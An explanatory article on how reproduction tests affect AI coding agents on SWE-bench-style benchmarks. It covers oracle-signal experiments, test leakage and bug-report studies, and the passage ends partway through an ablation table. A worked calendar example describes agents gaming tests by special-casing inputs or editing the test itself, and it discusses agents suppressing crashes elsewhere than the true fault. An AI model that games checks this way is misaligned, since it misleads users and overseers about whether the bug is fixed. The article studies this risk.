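# Reproduction tests in AI bug repair: why they help so much, and whether models cheat on them

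## Reproduction tests and how bug-repair agents are judged

A reproduction test is a small program that fails while a bug is present and passes once the bug is fixed. Programmers write these tests to identify what is going wrong and, later, to confirm that the fix worked. The tests have also become important in research on AI coding agents, which are language models set up to read, change and run code on their own. In *ORACLE-SWE*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave agents five kinds of correct information about the problems they had to solve, and a reproduction test raised the success rate more than any of the others. Li and colleagues also raise the concern that an agent that knows which test it has to pass might satisfy the test without fixing the bug.

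### What an agent receives and what it does

The work starts with an issue, a bug report or request posted on a software project's page on GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) collected more than two thousand real issues, which average 195 words and refer to codebases that average 438,000 lines. An issue is resolved with a patch, a file that lists the lines of code to remove and add. Human developers usually submit a patch in a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers review and may merge into the code. The patch that the project's own developers accepted is the developer fix (papers often call it the "gold patch").

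A test is a short piece of code that runs some part of the program and checks the result. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from SymPy, an algebra library. A user had reported that the function kernS crashed on (2*x)/(x-1). The developers' test calls kernS on that expression and checks that the result is correct, so it fails on the old code and passes on the repaired code. A regression test instead covers behaviour that already worked and must keep working.

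*Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (Jiang, Lo and Liu, 2025) divides a repair system into the model and a scaffold, the ordinary software that carries out the model's commands and returns the output. It calls a system an agent only if the model picks its own next step, and a pipeline if human designers fixed the sequence beforehand. For most of their runs, Li and colleagues used SWE-agent, a minimal agent that gives the model a command line, a file editor and at most 120 steps.

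These agents tend to work in a loop. They search the code for the likely source of the problem, write a script or test that reproduces it, edit the code, and run the tests again. If something still fails, they go back to editing or searching. Without extra help, Li and colleagues' agents made about nine edits and ran about a dozen test commands per task. Much therefore depends on the quality of the test. *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) starts from the observation that a passing test is treated as evidence about the reported defect even if the test has little to do with it.

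Bug reports seldom come with a ready-to-run test. *AssertFlip* (Khatib, Mathews and Nagappan, 2025) cites an earlier count for Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in Java libraries, in which only 4% of the reports included a failing test. It also cites a finding that in the projects behind SWE-bench, no such test existed before the fix, and developers typically added one in the same pull request. The people who notice a bug often don't know the code well enough to write a test for it. Defects4J nevertheless gives repair tools tests that expose each bug, taken from the developers' fix or from later changes. SWE-bench doesn't provide these tests, and Martinez and Franch (2026), in *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards*, consider that closer to the position of a developer with a fresh report.

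An agent usually has to write its own reproduction test, and it may import a module that doesn't exist or misread the issue and check for the wrong result. The test then fails on the buggy code, as a reproduction test should, but for a reason unrelated to the bug, and it still fails after the developers' fix. This is called a fail-to-fail test.

### How SWE-bench scores a patch

Jimenez and colleagues built the SWE-bench benchmark from the history of 12 Python projects, which supplied both its tasks and its tests. They gathered about 90,000 pull requests and kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue, and that changed the project's test files. They then separated the changes to test files in each pull request from the developer's fix.

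Next they ran the developers' tests twice, once on the old code and once with the developer fix in place. A test that fails before the fix and passes after it is a fail-to-pass test. A test that passes both times is a pass-to-pass test, the benchmark's term for a regression test. Jimenez and colleagues threw out every task without a fail-to-pass test. They did the same with tasks whose tests call a function that the developer fix introduced, since nobody could be expected to guess its name. That left 2,294 tasks.

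The agent gets the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. It normally does not see the hidden tests, meaning the fail-to-pass and regression tests that will decide whether its patch counts as a success. (Many of the regression tests already sit in the project, where the agent can run them, but it doesn't know which ones count.) Once the agent has submitted a patch, the grading program

1. resets the code to its original state,
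2. adds the developers' version of the tests,
3. applies the agent's patch, and
4. runs the tests.

The patch succeeds only if every fail-to-pass test and every regression test passes. A test missing from the results counts as a failure, and there is no partial credit. The patch does not have to resemble the developer's fix, and no human reads it. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution*, a survey from November 2026, still describes success in much the same terms.

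The median SWE-bench task has 51 regression tests and one fail-to-pass test. A patch that breaks working code is therefore fairly likely to fail a test, but checking whether it fixes the reported bug often depends on a single test.

Most of the experiments in the following sections use one of three successors, which keep this scoring rule:

- SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of the original tasks, which OpenAI selected with the help of 93 software developers who screened the issues for clarity and the tests for fairness.
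- SWE-bench-Live, from Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-bench Goes Live!*, is an automatically built and updatable collection of issues created since 2024, with 1,319 tasks from 93 projects at its launch.
- SWE-bench Pro, from Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, has 1,865 longer tasks from 41 projects in several programming languages, each with a list of requirements that people wrote to remove ambiguity.

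Two of the three benchmarks became outdated quickly. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. By then, the pass rate of frontier models on Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and an audit had found roughly 30% of the tasks to be broken.

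Because the benchmark includes the developer fix and the hidden tests, an experimenter can also give the agent information taken from them, as if the agent had found it without error. Li and colleagues call this information an oracle signal. Their reproduction test signal consists of the benchmark's own fail-to-pass tests and the command that runs them, so in that experiment the agent can see the tests used to judge whether the bug is gone.

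### A worked example

Suppose a calendar library contains this function, which treats every fourth year as a leap year:

```python
def days_in_february(year):
    if year % 4 == 0:
        return 29
    return 28
```

The actual rule is that century years are leap years only when they divide by 400, so the year 2000 had a 29 February and 1900 did not. A user files an issue to report that February 1900 comes out with 29 days. The agent receives the issue and, with it, a reproduction test:

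```python
def test_february_1900():
    assert days_in_february(1900) == 28
```

The developers' own change, which the agent does not see, contains the full century rule and three tests. The tests check that February has 28 days in 1900 and 2100 and 29 days in 2000. The old code gets 1900 and 2100 wrong, so those two are fail-to-pass tests. It gets 2000 right, more or less by luck, so the test for 2000 is a regression test even though it is new.

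Now take four patches that an agent might submit:

- The full rule changes the condition to `year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)`.
- The special case keeps the old condition and puts `if year == 1900: return 28` above it.
- The edited test leaves the function alone and changes the 28 in the reproduction test to 29.
- The no-centuries rule changes the condition to `year % 4 == 0 and year % 100 != 0`. It is an honest attempt at the real rule that forgets about years like 2000.

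After each of these, the reproduction test in the agent's working copy passes. The hidden tests give a different picture:

| Patch | Agent's copy of the 1900 test | Hidden test, 1900 | Hidden test, 2100 | Hidden test, 2000 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rule | pass | pass | pass | pass | Resolved |
| Special case | pass | pass | fail | pass | Partially Resolved |
| Edited test | pass | fail | fail | pass | No-Op |
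| No-centuries rule | pass | pass | pass | fail | Breaking Resolved |

The names in the last column come from Jimenez and colleagues, who sort patches by which hidden tests they pass. "Partially Resolved" patches pass some but not all of the fail-to-pass tests, and "No-Op" patches pass none; neither kind breaks anything. "Breaking Resolved" patches fix the reported problem but cause at least one regression test to fail. A patch counts as a success only if it passes every fail-to-pass test and breaks no regression tests.

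Small changes to the tests would change these outcomes. If the developers had written a fail-to-pass test for 1900 only, as would be typical given the median of one, the special case would have counted as a success. The no-centuries rule would also have counted as a success if there had been no test for 2000. The edited test fails only because the grading program runs a copy of the test that the agent has not altered. If an experimenter gives an agent both fail-to-pass tests as an oracle signal, the agent can special-case 1900 and 2100 and pass every test. Someone would then have to read the patch or run more tests to notice.

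A patch that passes its reproduction test can still be wrong in three ways, which discussions of "cheating" tend to conflate.

Test overfitting means that a patch, intentionally or not, passes the tests the agent saw but fails others that a correct fix would pass. The no-centuries rule and the special case for 1900 are both examples. Evaluators measure overfitting by running the patch on additional tests that the developer's fix passes and counting the failures.

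A partial patch fixes one symptom in the issue and leaves others. Suppose the user in the issue above had also reported that a separate function, which counts the days in a year, returns 366 for 1900. An agent could correctly add the full century rule to `days_in_february` and pass the reproduction test without changing the other function. A reviewer can find such a patch by checking the patched program for each symptom in the issue. The hidden tests may do this, but only if the developers tested both functions.

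Circumvention means deliberately making a test pass without fixing the bug, for instance by special-casing the test's inputs or editing the test. Unlike test overfitting or a partial patch, it requires intent, which the code alone may not show. A programmer who believed that 1900 was the only exception in the calendar would write the same special case in good faith, and an agent might edit a test because it had concluded, rightly or wrongly, that the test was mistaken. The agent's written reasoning and instructions can help distinguish these cases. For example, an edit to a test is stronger evidence of circumvention if the agent had been told to leave the tests alone.

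## An experiment that gave agents five kinds of perfect information

Designers of repair agents have built separate components for finding the code to change, working out how that code runs, and reproducing the bug. Li and colleagues at Microsoft and the Georgia Institute of Technology wanted to know which component is most worth improving, so they gave the agent the correct answer to one job at a time. How much a perfect answer helps the agent indicates how much a better component for that job could help, so there is little point in refining a component if even a perfect answer barely helps.

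The agent had the full text of the issue in every condition. The baseline was the issue alone, and every other condition added one or more oracle signals. The experiment therefore did not compare a test with a written description, or measure how an agent would do with a test and no bug report.

### How the researchers extracted the signals

Li and colleagues chose five signals that earlier work on repair agents had studied most. They wrote rule-based programs to extract each signal from the developer's fix and the benchmark's tests, and checked the output by hand.

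To provide the reproduction test signal, Li and colleagues put the source code of the fail-to-pass tests in the agent's instructions and installed the tests in its copy of the project, so it could rerun them after each edit and read the errors. For the calendar bug in the previous section, the agent would get the tests for 1900 and 2100. Real signals can be much larger. For one task in Django, a Python framework for building websites, the agent received eight tests. Among other things, these show that a new setting is named `violation_error_code`, and that a database constraint with a custom code must not count as equal to the same constraint without one.

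The regression test signal gives the agent the command that runs the project's existing tests and a list of the tests that must still pass. Working out how to run the tests can be fiddly in a large project.

The edit location signal lists every place where the developer's fix changes the code, with the file, the class or function, and the line numbers. For a task in vuls, a security scanner written in Go, it gives three line ranges in one file and one in another, and the surrounding code.

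The API usage signal lists the function calls that the developer fix adds or changes. For each call, the agent sees the arguments, roughly where the call belongs, and the definition of the function unless it is built into the language. An example from Sphinx, a program that generates documentation, includes this entry:

```python
result.append(addnodes.desc_sig_punctuation('', ', '))
```

The signal also places this call near line 112 of the file to be edited. API usage therefore contains pieces of the developer fix word for word. Excluding built-in functions, about 82% of the listed calls are to functions inside the project, and the rest are to outside libraries. For the calendar bug, the list would be empty because the corrected condition doesn't call any function.

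Execution context takes more work to extract. When a Python program crashes, it prints a stack trace, the chain of function calls that led to the error. Li and colleagues ran the fail-to-pass tests on the buggy code, saved the trace, and added the source lines around each call. They removed the calls inside the test functions so that the trace would not reveal the tests.

But many bugs leave no useful trace. In the calendar example, `days_in_february(1900)` returns 29 without crashing. The error occurs only when the test compares 29 with 28, so the trace doesn't include the faulty function. For cases like this, Li and colleagues inserted a recorder at the lines that the developers later changed, and it saved the deepest chain of calls it could observe. They used the recorder for all the Go tasks, where most reproduction tests failed at the build stage, before any code ran.

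### Tasks, models and instructions

Li and colleagues dropped tasks where the developer's fix failed its own tests and tasks where the fail-to-pass tests could not run separately from the others. This left 1,243 tasks: 459 from SWE-bench Verified, 353 from SWE-bench-Live, and 431 from SWE-bench Pro (220 in Python and 211 in Go).

The agent was SWE-agent, limited to 120 steps. Li and colleagues ran it on Verified with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, and on Live and Pro with GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4o was an old model by then, but it was useful because GPT-5 resolves over 70% of Verified without help, which leaves little room for a signal to improve the result, and because GPT-4o is less likely to have seen the Verified tasks in training. Li and colleagues ran the baseline and each single-signal condition three times and averaged the results.

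They added each signal to the agent's opening instructions, in most cases as the work of a "colleague", and told the agent to trust it fully. This was meant to reduce random variation between runs. The April 2026 version of the paper prints the prompts, and they differ between conditions in more than the signal:

- With the issue alone, the agent should write a script that reproduces the error, fix the code, rerun the script, and think about edge cases.
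- With reproduction tests, the agent need not write its own. It must pass all the supplied tests before it submits. The prompt adds: "Due to time limit, do not run the regression tests in the repository."
- With regression tests, the agent writes its own reproduction script and must pass both the script and the listed tests.
- With edit locations, the agent must edit every listed place and nothing else. It writes its own reproduction script, and here too it should leave the regression tests alone.
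- With API usage, the agent must use every listed call with exactly the same arguments.

Execution context came with no such orders. The agent received the traces as hints.

The prompt for reproduction tests does not forbid editing the tests or special-casing their inputs. An agent that did either would not have disobeyed an explicit instruction, but it would have failed to resolve the issue.

### What each signal added

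All five signals raised the success rate, by very different amounts. These are the pooled results for the tasks that Li and colleagues classed as bug fixes:

| Information given to the agent | Bugs resolved | Gain over the issue alone |
|---|---|---|
| Issue alone | 23.2% | |
| Issue and regression tests | 29.2% | 6.0 points |
| Issue and edit location | 37.1% | 13.9 points |
| Issue and API usage | 37.7% | 14.5 points |
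| Issue and execution context | 39.8% | 16.6 points |
| Issue and reproduction tests | 67.3% | 44.1 points |

The gain from reproduction tests is more than two and a half times the next largest. The agents failed on about 77% of the bugs with the issue alone and on about 33% with the tests. The three signals in the middle produced similar gains, so their order may not mean much.

Regression tests have a small effect because they contain no information about the reported bug, though they can stop an agent from submitting a patch that breaks working code. For example, a test that checks that February 2000 still has 29 days doesn't help an agent that has no idea how to fix the calendar function.

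It is more surprising that API usage did not help more, since it contains fragments of the answer. Li and colleagues looked at 50 tasks from Verified, the benchmark where API usage helped least. Most of the calls listed for those tasks were to basic built-in functions, and many of the others were to popular libraries such as Django and SymPy, whose functions the models could probably already use. Verified was also the only benchmark where edit location helped more than API usage and execution context. On Live and Pro, the signals ranked in the same order as in the table.

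The ranking also held for the other two kinds of task in the benchmarks, new features and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). New features were generally harder for the agents. "Reproduction test" is a slightly odd name here, since there is no bug to reproduce. The test for a new feature fails because the feature doesn't exist yet, and, as in the Django example, the agent can learn from it which names the developers used.

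Perfect signals are better than anything an agent would find for itself, so Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with signals that a stronger model had extracted, using a sample of 100 tasks per dataset. The signals ranked in broadly the same order.

These numbers come from models released in 2024 and 2025, so the sizes of the gains are not a reliable guide to current models. Frontier models now solve about 80% of Pro's public tasks, so no signal could add more than about 20 points there. The experiment also can't show whether the signals would rank in the same order for current models.

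### Why some traces helped more than others

The figure for execution context averages over two kinds of data. The native traces, which the program printed when it crashed, helped much more than the call chains that Li and colleagues collected with their recorder.

In one of the paper's examples, a test for attrs, a Python library that generates routine code for programmers, fails with the message "invalid syntax". The native trace runs from `define`, which a user of the library would call, through a series of internal functions to `_compile_and_eval`, where the library tries to compile code it has just generated. An agent that reads this trace knows what kind of failure occurred, where it surfaced, and which functions handled the data on the way. The generated code is evidently malformed, and the function that wrote it must be somewhere in the chain.

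A collected call chain has no such message. It is collected when the program doesn't crash, typically because the program calculated a wrong value instead. The chain shows how execution reached the lines that the developers later changed, but it doesn't mark those lines as faulty or hint at what is wrong with them. For the calendar bug, it would show only that something called `days_in_february`.

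Li and colleagues attribute the difference to this contrast between explicit and implicit errors. But the two kinds of trace come from different tasks, so the comparison does not separate the quality of the trace from the difficulty of the bug. Bugs that crash a program may simply be easier to fix once an agent has any help at all. Native traces were available for only about a quarter of the tasks, which limits how much an agent could gain from using them better.

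### Other evidence on edit location

The modest gain from perfect locations is worth checking, because many agent designs put a lot of effort into finding the right code to edit. Two other studies from 2026 also gave agents these locations.

*From Finding to Fixing* (2026) reports even smaller gains than Li and colleagues found. Agents that received the correct files, or the correct symbols (named pieces of code such as functions), resolved 0.8 to 4.6 percentage points more tasks than agents without them. The settings included Verified, the bugs in Pro, and SWE-bench Multimodal, whose tasks involve visual software. Agents given these locations did use fewer tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) in every setting, though.

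Two differences between the studies may explain the gap between 14 points and 5 or less. The agents in *From Finding to Fixing* already resolved about half of the Pro bugs without help, so they were presumably better at finding the code on their own. The studies also gave agents different information. Li and colleagues supplied exact line ranges and told the agent to change all of them, which showed it how much code to change as well as where. But both studies suggest that agents often fail for reasons other than looking in the wrong place.

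*From Finding to Fixing* has some evidence on what that reason might be. Its agents did better when given a statement of the bug's cause than when given the correct symbols in three of four settings, by 1.6 to 4.8 points. On the Pro bugs they did slightly worse, at 52.9% against 53.8%. In the other three settings, agents given both the cause and the symbols beat those given only the symbols by 3.8 to 8.4 points. A bug's location seems to be more useful to an agent that also knows the cause.

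In *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026), telling an agent which files the developers had changed lowered its main score. The tasks in this benchmark are crashes of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and an agent succeeds if the crash no longer occurs. An agent running Google's Gemini 3 Pro resolved 75.0% of the crashes unaided and 69.4% with this information, while the share of patches equivalent to the developers' own fix rose from 15.3% to 17.2%. Both differences are small. A possible explanation for their opposite directions is that an agent without the locations more often suppresses the crash somewhere other than where the developers fixed it. A benchmark that only checks whether the crash is gone would then give the less informed agent a higher score.

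### Combining the signals

Li and colleagues also gave agents several signals at once. Reproduction tests, edit locations and API usage worked especially well in pairs, with much larger gains than any of them had alone. Edit locations became far more useful when combined with a reproduction test. This fits the results on bug causes above, since the agent learns which lines to change from the location, and the test's errors help it infer how to change them. Regression tests added little even when combined with other signals.

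In a further experiment, the researchers added the signals one at a time until the agent had all five. The success rate rose with each addition, and the order made less than two points' difference. With all five signals, all four pairings of model and benchmark reached at least 97%.

Li and colleagues reasonably take this as support for their choice of signals, since almost nothing an agent needed seems to be missing from the list. The result is weaker evidence of the agents' ability to repair software. An agent with all five signals knows which lines to edit, which functions to call with which arguments, and which tests its fix must pass, so the remaining work is closer to assembling the developers' fix than to finding one.

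The 97% figure also helps explain why agents failed to fix about a third of the bugs with reproduction tests alone. The agents could see and rerun every fail-to-pass test that would count, so they must have either failed to make those tests pass within 120 steps or broken something that worked before. If breakage were the main cause, adding regression tests should have helped a lot, and it didn't. In many cases, then, the agent seems to have been unable to write a patch that passed the test even though it could see and run it.

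This is only weak evidence against the worry that an agent with a test will always find a way to pass it without fixing the bug. It is weak because special-casing, which is trivial for a function that returns the number of days in February, is much harder for eight tests of a web framework, and because editing the tests would not have raised the score.

### How the agents behaved

Li and colleagues counted the agents' actions in each condition. With reproduction tests, agents read an average of 4.4 files, down from 8.0, and ran an average of 4.7 test commands, down from 11.5.

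The drop in files read is probably a real effect of the information. A test has to import the code it checks and call it by name, so the agent can see where to start reading. Edit locations also reduced the number of files read, as expected.

The drop in test commands is harder to interpret. An agent given only the issue has to write a script, check whether it reproduces the bug, and often correct it. The supplied tests make this work unnecessary. But Li and colleagues also told the agents in this condition that they didn't need to write a reproduction and should not run the regression tests, so some of the decline must come from agents following those instructions.

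The other signals changed behaviour in different ways:

- Execution context did not reduce the number of files read, since the traces point to additional code, but agents made far fewer edits. Li and colleagues think that the agents understood the code better before they changed it.
- API usage led to more reading and more editing. Agents had to look up the functions and often needed several attempts to use them correctly, which made this the most expensive signal per task.
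- Regression tests left behaviour much as it was. They did raise the cost, because the agent had to run them and then read long lists of results.

When agents received several signals together, the number of steps first fell and then rose, apparently because the agents needed extra attempts to combine the information. Costs fell less than the number of steps did, because the signals and the test output add a lot of text for the model to process.

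### Limits of the design

The most important limitation is that agents given the reproduction tests could run the same tests that would later be used to grade them. Only the regression tests checked their fixes against something they hadn't already tried. The scores of 23.2% and 67.3% therefore compare agents that didn't have the main grading tests in advance with agents that did.

The 67.3% may therefore include some overfitted patches, and their number cannot be determined from the pass rate. Li and colleagues read a small sample of the patches to look for overfitting.

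The instructions make the problem somewhat worse. Agents with reproduction tests had to pass all of them before submitting, while the reminder to think about edge cases appeared only in the default prompt. The ban on running regression tests removed the most obvious way for an agent to notice that its patch had broken something. A developer who wanted a sound fix would be unlikely to give these instructions together. But the ban could only have lowered the measured success rate, because the grading program ran the regression tests regardless. Without the ban, the advantage of reproduction tests might have been a little larger.

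The instructions may also have made some of the other signals less useful. A developer's fix can include changes that don't affect the tests, and a bug often has more than one good fix. An agent that must edit every listed line, or use every listed call with the same arguments, cannot choose a simpler solution. Li and colleagues acknowledge that presenting the signals differently could shift the results slightly, and say they could not afford to repeat the whole study with different prompts. The reproduction tests were so far ahead that new wording seems unlikely to change which signal came first.

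Finally, the design treats a reproduction test as one signal, although it serves at least two purposes. The agent can run the test to check its work, and the test also specifies exactly what behaviour the developers wanted, sometimes including details that can't be worked out from the issue. The 44-point gain covers both, and the single-signal comparison has no condition that separates them.

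## Whether the gain comes from the test or from the requirement it states

Suppose a user of the calendar library files a second issue. The call `days_in_february(0)` returns 29, but there was no year 0, since the historical calendar goes straight from 1 BC to AD 1. The issue leaves open what the function should do instead. It could return 0, return nothing, or stop with an error. The developers decide on an error and write this test:

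```python
def test_year_zero():
    with pytest.raises(ValueError, match="no year zero"):
        days_in_february(0)
```

The test passes only if the call raises a `ValueError`, Python's standard error for an unsuitable value, with a message containing "no year zero".

Giving an agent this test along with the issue helps it in three ways, and each could explain the 44-point gain that Li and colleagues measured. The specification explanation is that the agent learns the developers want an error instead of a number. The feedback explanation is that the agent can run the test after each edit and correct its mistakes. The leakage explanation is that the agent learns the exact wording of the error message, which the hidden test requires but no programmer could have worked out from the issue.

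If the test helps mainly by specifying the required behaviour, a clear description in English should help about as much, and the gain should be largest where the issue is vague. If it helps mainly by providing feedback, an agent that can read the test but not run it should lose most of the gain, and a runnable test should help even when the issue is already precise. If it helps mainly by leaking details of the hidden tests, the gain should come mostly from tasks whose hidden tests require details missing from the issue, and a test written by someone who had never seen the hidden tests should help much less.

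The answer affects what a software team should do. If the gain comes from the specification, the team could get most of it by writing better issues. If it comes from feedback, the team would need runnable tests. If it comes from leakage, it is largely an artefact of how benchmarks grade patches, and a real project would see little of it.

Specification and leakage are hard to separate because both concern what the test contains. A detail counts as leakage if a competent programmer could not have inferred it from the issue and the code. The `ValueError` is arguably fair, especially if other functions in the library raise it for bad input, but the exact message is not.

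### Replacing the test with a description

In a revised version of their paper, Li and colleagues replaced the test bodies with a prose summary of the requirements. The summary contained no code or assertions (the lines that compare the actual result with the expected one). The contribution of the reproduction test signal fell by only 4%.

This result favours the specification explanation and shifts the paper's emphasis. The earlier version attributed the gain partly to the error output agents saw when they ran the tests. The revised version lists "task requirements" as the information a reproduction test captures.

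The paper leaves three things unclear. One is whether the 4% is in percentage points or relative to the original gain. Applied to the bug fixes, a four-point drop would leave a gain of about 40 points, and a 4% relative drop would leave about 42. The difference matters little, because either gain would be more than twice the gain from execution context, the next best signal.

It matters much more whether the agents could still run the tests. In the main experiment, the agent had the tests both in its instructions and in its copy of the project, where it could run them. If the researchers removed the tests from both and supplied only the summary, the result is strong evidence against the feedback explanation. If they changed only the instructions, the agent could still run the tests and see the errors, or read the test file. The experiment would then show only that agents don't need the test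 code in their instructions.

The last uncertainty is how much of the hidden grading criteria the summary carried over. For the year 0 test, a summary might read "the function should reject years that do not exist" or "the function should raise a `ValueError` whose message contains 'no year zero'". Both are prose without code or assertions, but an agent with the second summary knows everything it needs to pass the hidden test. The original signal also listed the names of the tests, which can reveal details too. One of the Django tests from the previous section is called `test_repr_with_violation_error_code`, which contains the exact name of the new setting.

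A summary can leak as much as a test, so the prose result can't settle the question of leakage. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may reveal the benchmark's grading criteria. They reply in part that agents also gained from reproduction tests written by another model, which the next section discusses. Those gains are hard to explain by leakage alone, but they don't show how much of the larger gain from the developers' own tests comes from leakage.

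A cleaner experiment would vary the factors separately. One group of agents would read the test but be unable to run it, and a second would run it and learn only whether it passed. A third would get a summary containing only details that the issue and the code imply.

With reproduction tests, the agents made 6.2 edits per task on average, compared with 8.8 with the issue alone. If the tests had helped mainly by allowing more trial and error, one might expect more edits. Instead, the agents seem to have known from the start what to write. This is weak evidence, because some of the extra edits the agents made when they had only the issue probably went into their own reproduction scripts.

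More recent models provide better evidence that precise prose can be enough. *SWEeper-Bench* (2026) tests agents on bugs in interactive software, which they normally have to find themselves. Five agents passed between 35.0% and 51.5% of the tasks under those conditions, and between 96.0% and 96.5% when given a written description of the bug and the expected behaviour.

The size of that improvement can't be compared with the gain from a reproduction test, because the baseline agents had no bug report. The 96% is more relevant, since a test could add at most four points to it. But these agents could try out their changes in a browser, so they had feedback even without a test. The fixes also seem to have been small. With the description, the median patch from GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the five models, changed 13 lines.

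### How often hidden tests require something the issue lacks

The leakage explanation depends on how many benchmark tasks resemble the year 0 example. OpenAI's two reviews of coding benchmarks give some idea.

For its February 2026 review of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI picked 138 of the 500 tasks, namely those that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers examined each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks, or about 82:

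- In 35.5% (about 49 tasks), the tests were too strict. They enforced particular implementation details and so rejected patches that worked.
- In 18.8% (about 26 tasks), the tests checked behaviour that the issue did not mention.
- The other 5.1% (about 7 tasks) had miscellaneous problems.

One of the over-strict tests comes from pylint, a program that checks Python code. The issue is a request for pylint's diagram tool to take account of type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable should hold. The developers' solution included a new function called `get_annotation`, and their test file imports that function by name, but the name does not appear in the issue. An agent can make the diagrams correct and still fail, because the test file crashes if it can't import the function. An agent with the reproduction test would see the name. OpenAI tried to filter out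 tasks with overly specific tests when it created SWE-bench Verified, but this one remained.

In one SymPy task, the issue describes one missing root in the results of the function `nthroot_mod`, but the developers' pull request fixed three separate issues, and the tests cover all three. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described bug correctly but failed the tests for the other two. An agent that saw these tests would learn about two bugs that the issue doesn't mention.

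Agents can also get such details from memory. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the reviewers had identified as almost impossible. The tests for one of them, in Django, require an `edit_only` parameter that the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django might have added this parameter around version 4.1. This complicates Li and colleagues' comparison, because the test adds less if an agent given only the issue already remembers some of the hidden details from the developer fix.

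OpenAI later reviewed the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 of them for two separate reviews. Investigator agents under human supervision judged 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) to be broken, and software engineers judged 249 (34.1%) to be. OpenAI describes four main kinds of flaw: over-strict tests, issues that omit requirements the tests enforce, misleading issues, and tests that are too weak. Weak tests make a task easier to pass, so they are not relevant here. The agents put 4.1% of the benchmark in that category and the engineers 9.4%, which leaves roughly a quarter of the benchmark with other flaws.

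These counts give a rough ceiling on leakage. If agents failed every flawed task with the issue alone and passed every one with the tests, that would add about 16 points on Verified and about 24 on Pro. Both are well below the 44-point gain, so leakage in the strict sense probably can't explain all of it. The comparison is loose because OpenAI did not audit the Verified tasks that o3 solved reliably, some of which o3 may have solved from memory, and neither review covered SWE-bench-Live.

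The results for different kinds of task also count somewhat against leakage. If leaked names were the main cause, reproduction tests should have helped much more with new features, where a test has to refer to things that don't exist yet. In the data from Li and colleagues, the gain was only slightly larger for new features (46.2 points) than for bug fixes (44.1) and refactoring (42.0).

However, in at least one part of the data, tests often used names that the old code lacks. Of 280 Go tasks, 271 had tests that failed while the program was being built, which in Go typically happens because the test uses a function, field or argument that doesn't exist yet. These tasks come from Pro, where the requirements written by people may already include the names, in which case the test adds no new information.

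Leakage will probably account for a larger share of the gain as models improve. A weak model fails many fair tasks, and a test can help with those. GPT-5 has fewer than 30 points left to gain on Verified, and the flawed tasks could account for more than half of them. On Pro, frontier models fail fewer public tasks than the number OpenAI considers broken. A reproduction test may now help the best models on these benchmarks mainly by supplying information they had no other way to get.

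### What helps agents in ordinary bug reports

Two studies from July 2026 left the benchmarks' bug reports unchanged and examined which parts of a report are associated with a successful repair.

*What Makes a Good Bug Report?* (Zimmermann, Premraj and colleagues, 2010) surveyed developers and users of the Apache, Eclipse and Mozilla projects about what human developers want in a bug report, and analysed 466 responses. Most developers found steps to reproduce, stack traces and test cases helpful, but these were also the hardest things for users to provide.

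Khatib, Mathews and colleagues, including Thomas Zimmermann, returned to the subject in *What Makes a Good Bug Report for an AI Agent?* (2026). They related 27 features of bug reports to 37,671 outcomes, from 87 repair agents on 433 issues from Verified. The effect sizes below come from a 2026 blog post of the same title about the study.

In *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents*, Bruno, Giagnorio and colleagues (2026) studied the 441 Verified issues they classed as bug reports. Two researchers read each issue and marked which words described the expected behaviour, the steps to reproduce the bug, its location, a suggested fix, and so on. A third resolved their disagreements. The team then ran a simple agent with three models (GPT-5-mini, MiniMax M2.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) three times on each issue.

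Both studies report odds ratios. An odds ratio of 2 means the odds of success are twice as high when the feature is present, so a 50% chance of success would rise to 67%. A ratio below 1 means the odds are lower.

| Feature of the report | Khatib and colleagues | Bruno and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested fix | 3.61 | 3.97 as code, 3.16 in words |
| Source code from the project | 2.82 | not comparable |
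| Reproduction | 2.52 for a script | 1.89 for steps (not significant) |
| Location of the bug | 2.33 | 1.89 to 2.75 (not significant) |
| Expected behaviour | not among the significant features | 1.18 (not significant) |
| Greater length (per standard deviation) | 0.49 | 0.64 |

The studies agree that suggested fixes are most strongly associated with success and that longer reports do worse. Bruno and colleagues note that an earlier study, *LLM-based Agents for Automated Bug Fixing* (Meng, Ma and colleagues, 2024), also found that information about the solution and the location mattered most.

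However, a suggested fix is often close to the answer, so it is unsurprising that an agent does better with one. Bruno and colleagues compared 114 suggestions with the developers' own patches and found that 68 described the complete solution, 29 described part of it, 13 described a different solution, and 4 were misleading.

The figures for reproduction steps are harder to interpret. About 85% of the reports contained some, which left few reports without them for comparison. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.70 to 5.12, which is compatible with a slight harm or a very large benefit. Both studies also report associations, which may not be causal. A user who can supply a short script or a likely fix may have found a bug that was easier to begin with, although both studies tried to account for differences in difficulty between issues.

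### What happened when researchers removed parts of the report

Both teams therefore also ran ablations, experiments that remove one part of the input at a time. Bruno and colleagues used the 65 reports that contained every main kind of information and compared each shortened version with the complete one:

| Removed from the report | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction steps and expected behaviour | 0.82 | 0.56 to 1.21 |
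| Location | 0.78 | 0.53 to 1.14 |
| Suggested fixes | 0.65 | 0.45 to 0.95 |
| Location and suggested fixes | 0.42 | 0.29 to 0.61 |
| All of the above | 0.38 | 0.27 to 0.56 |

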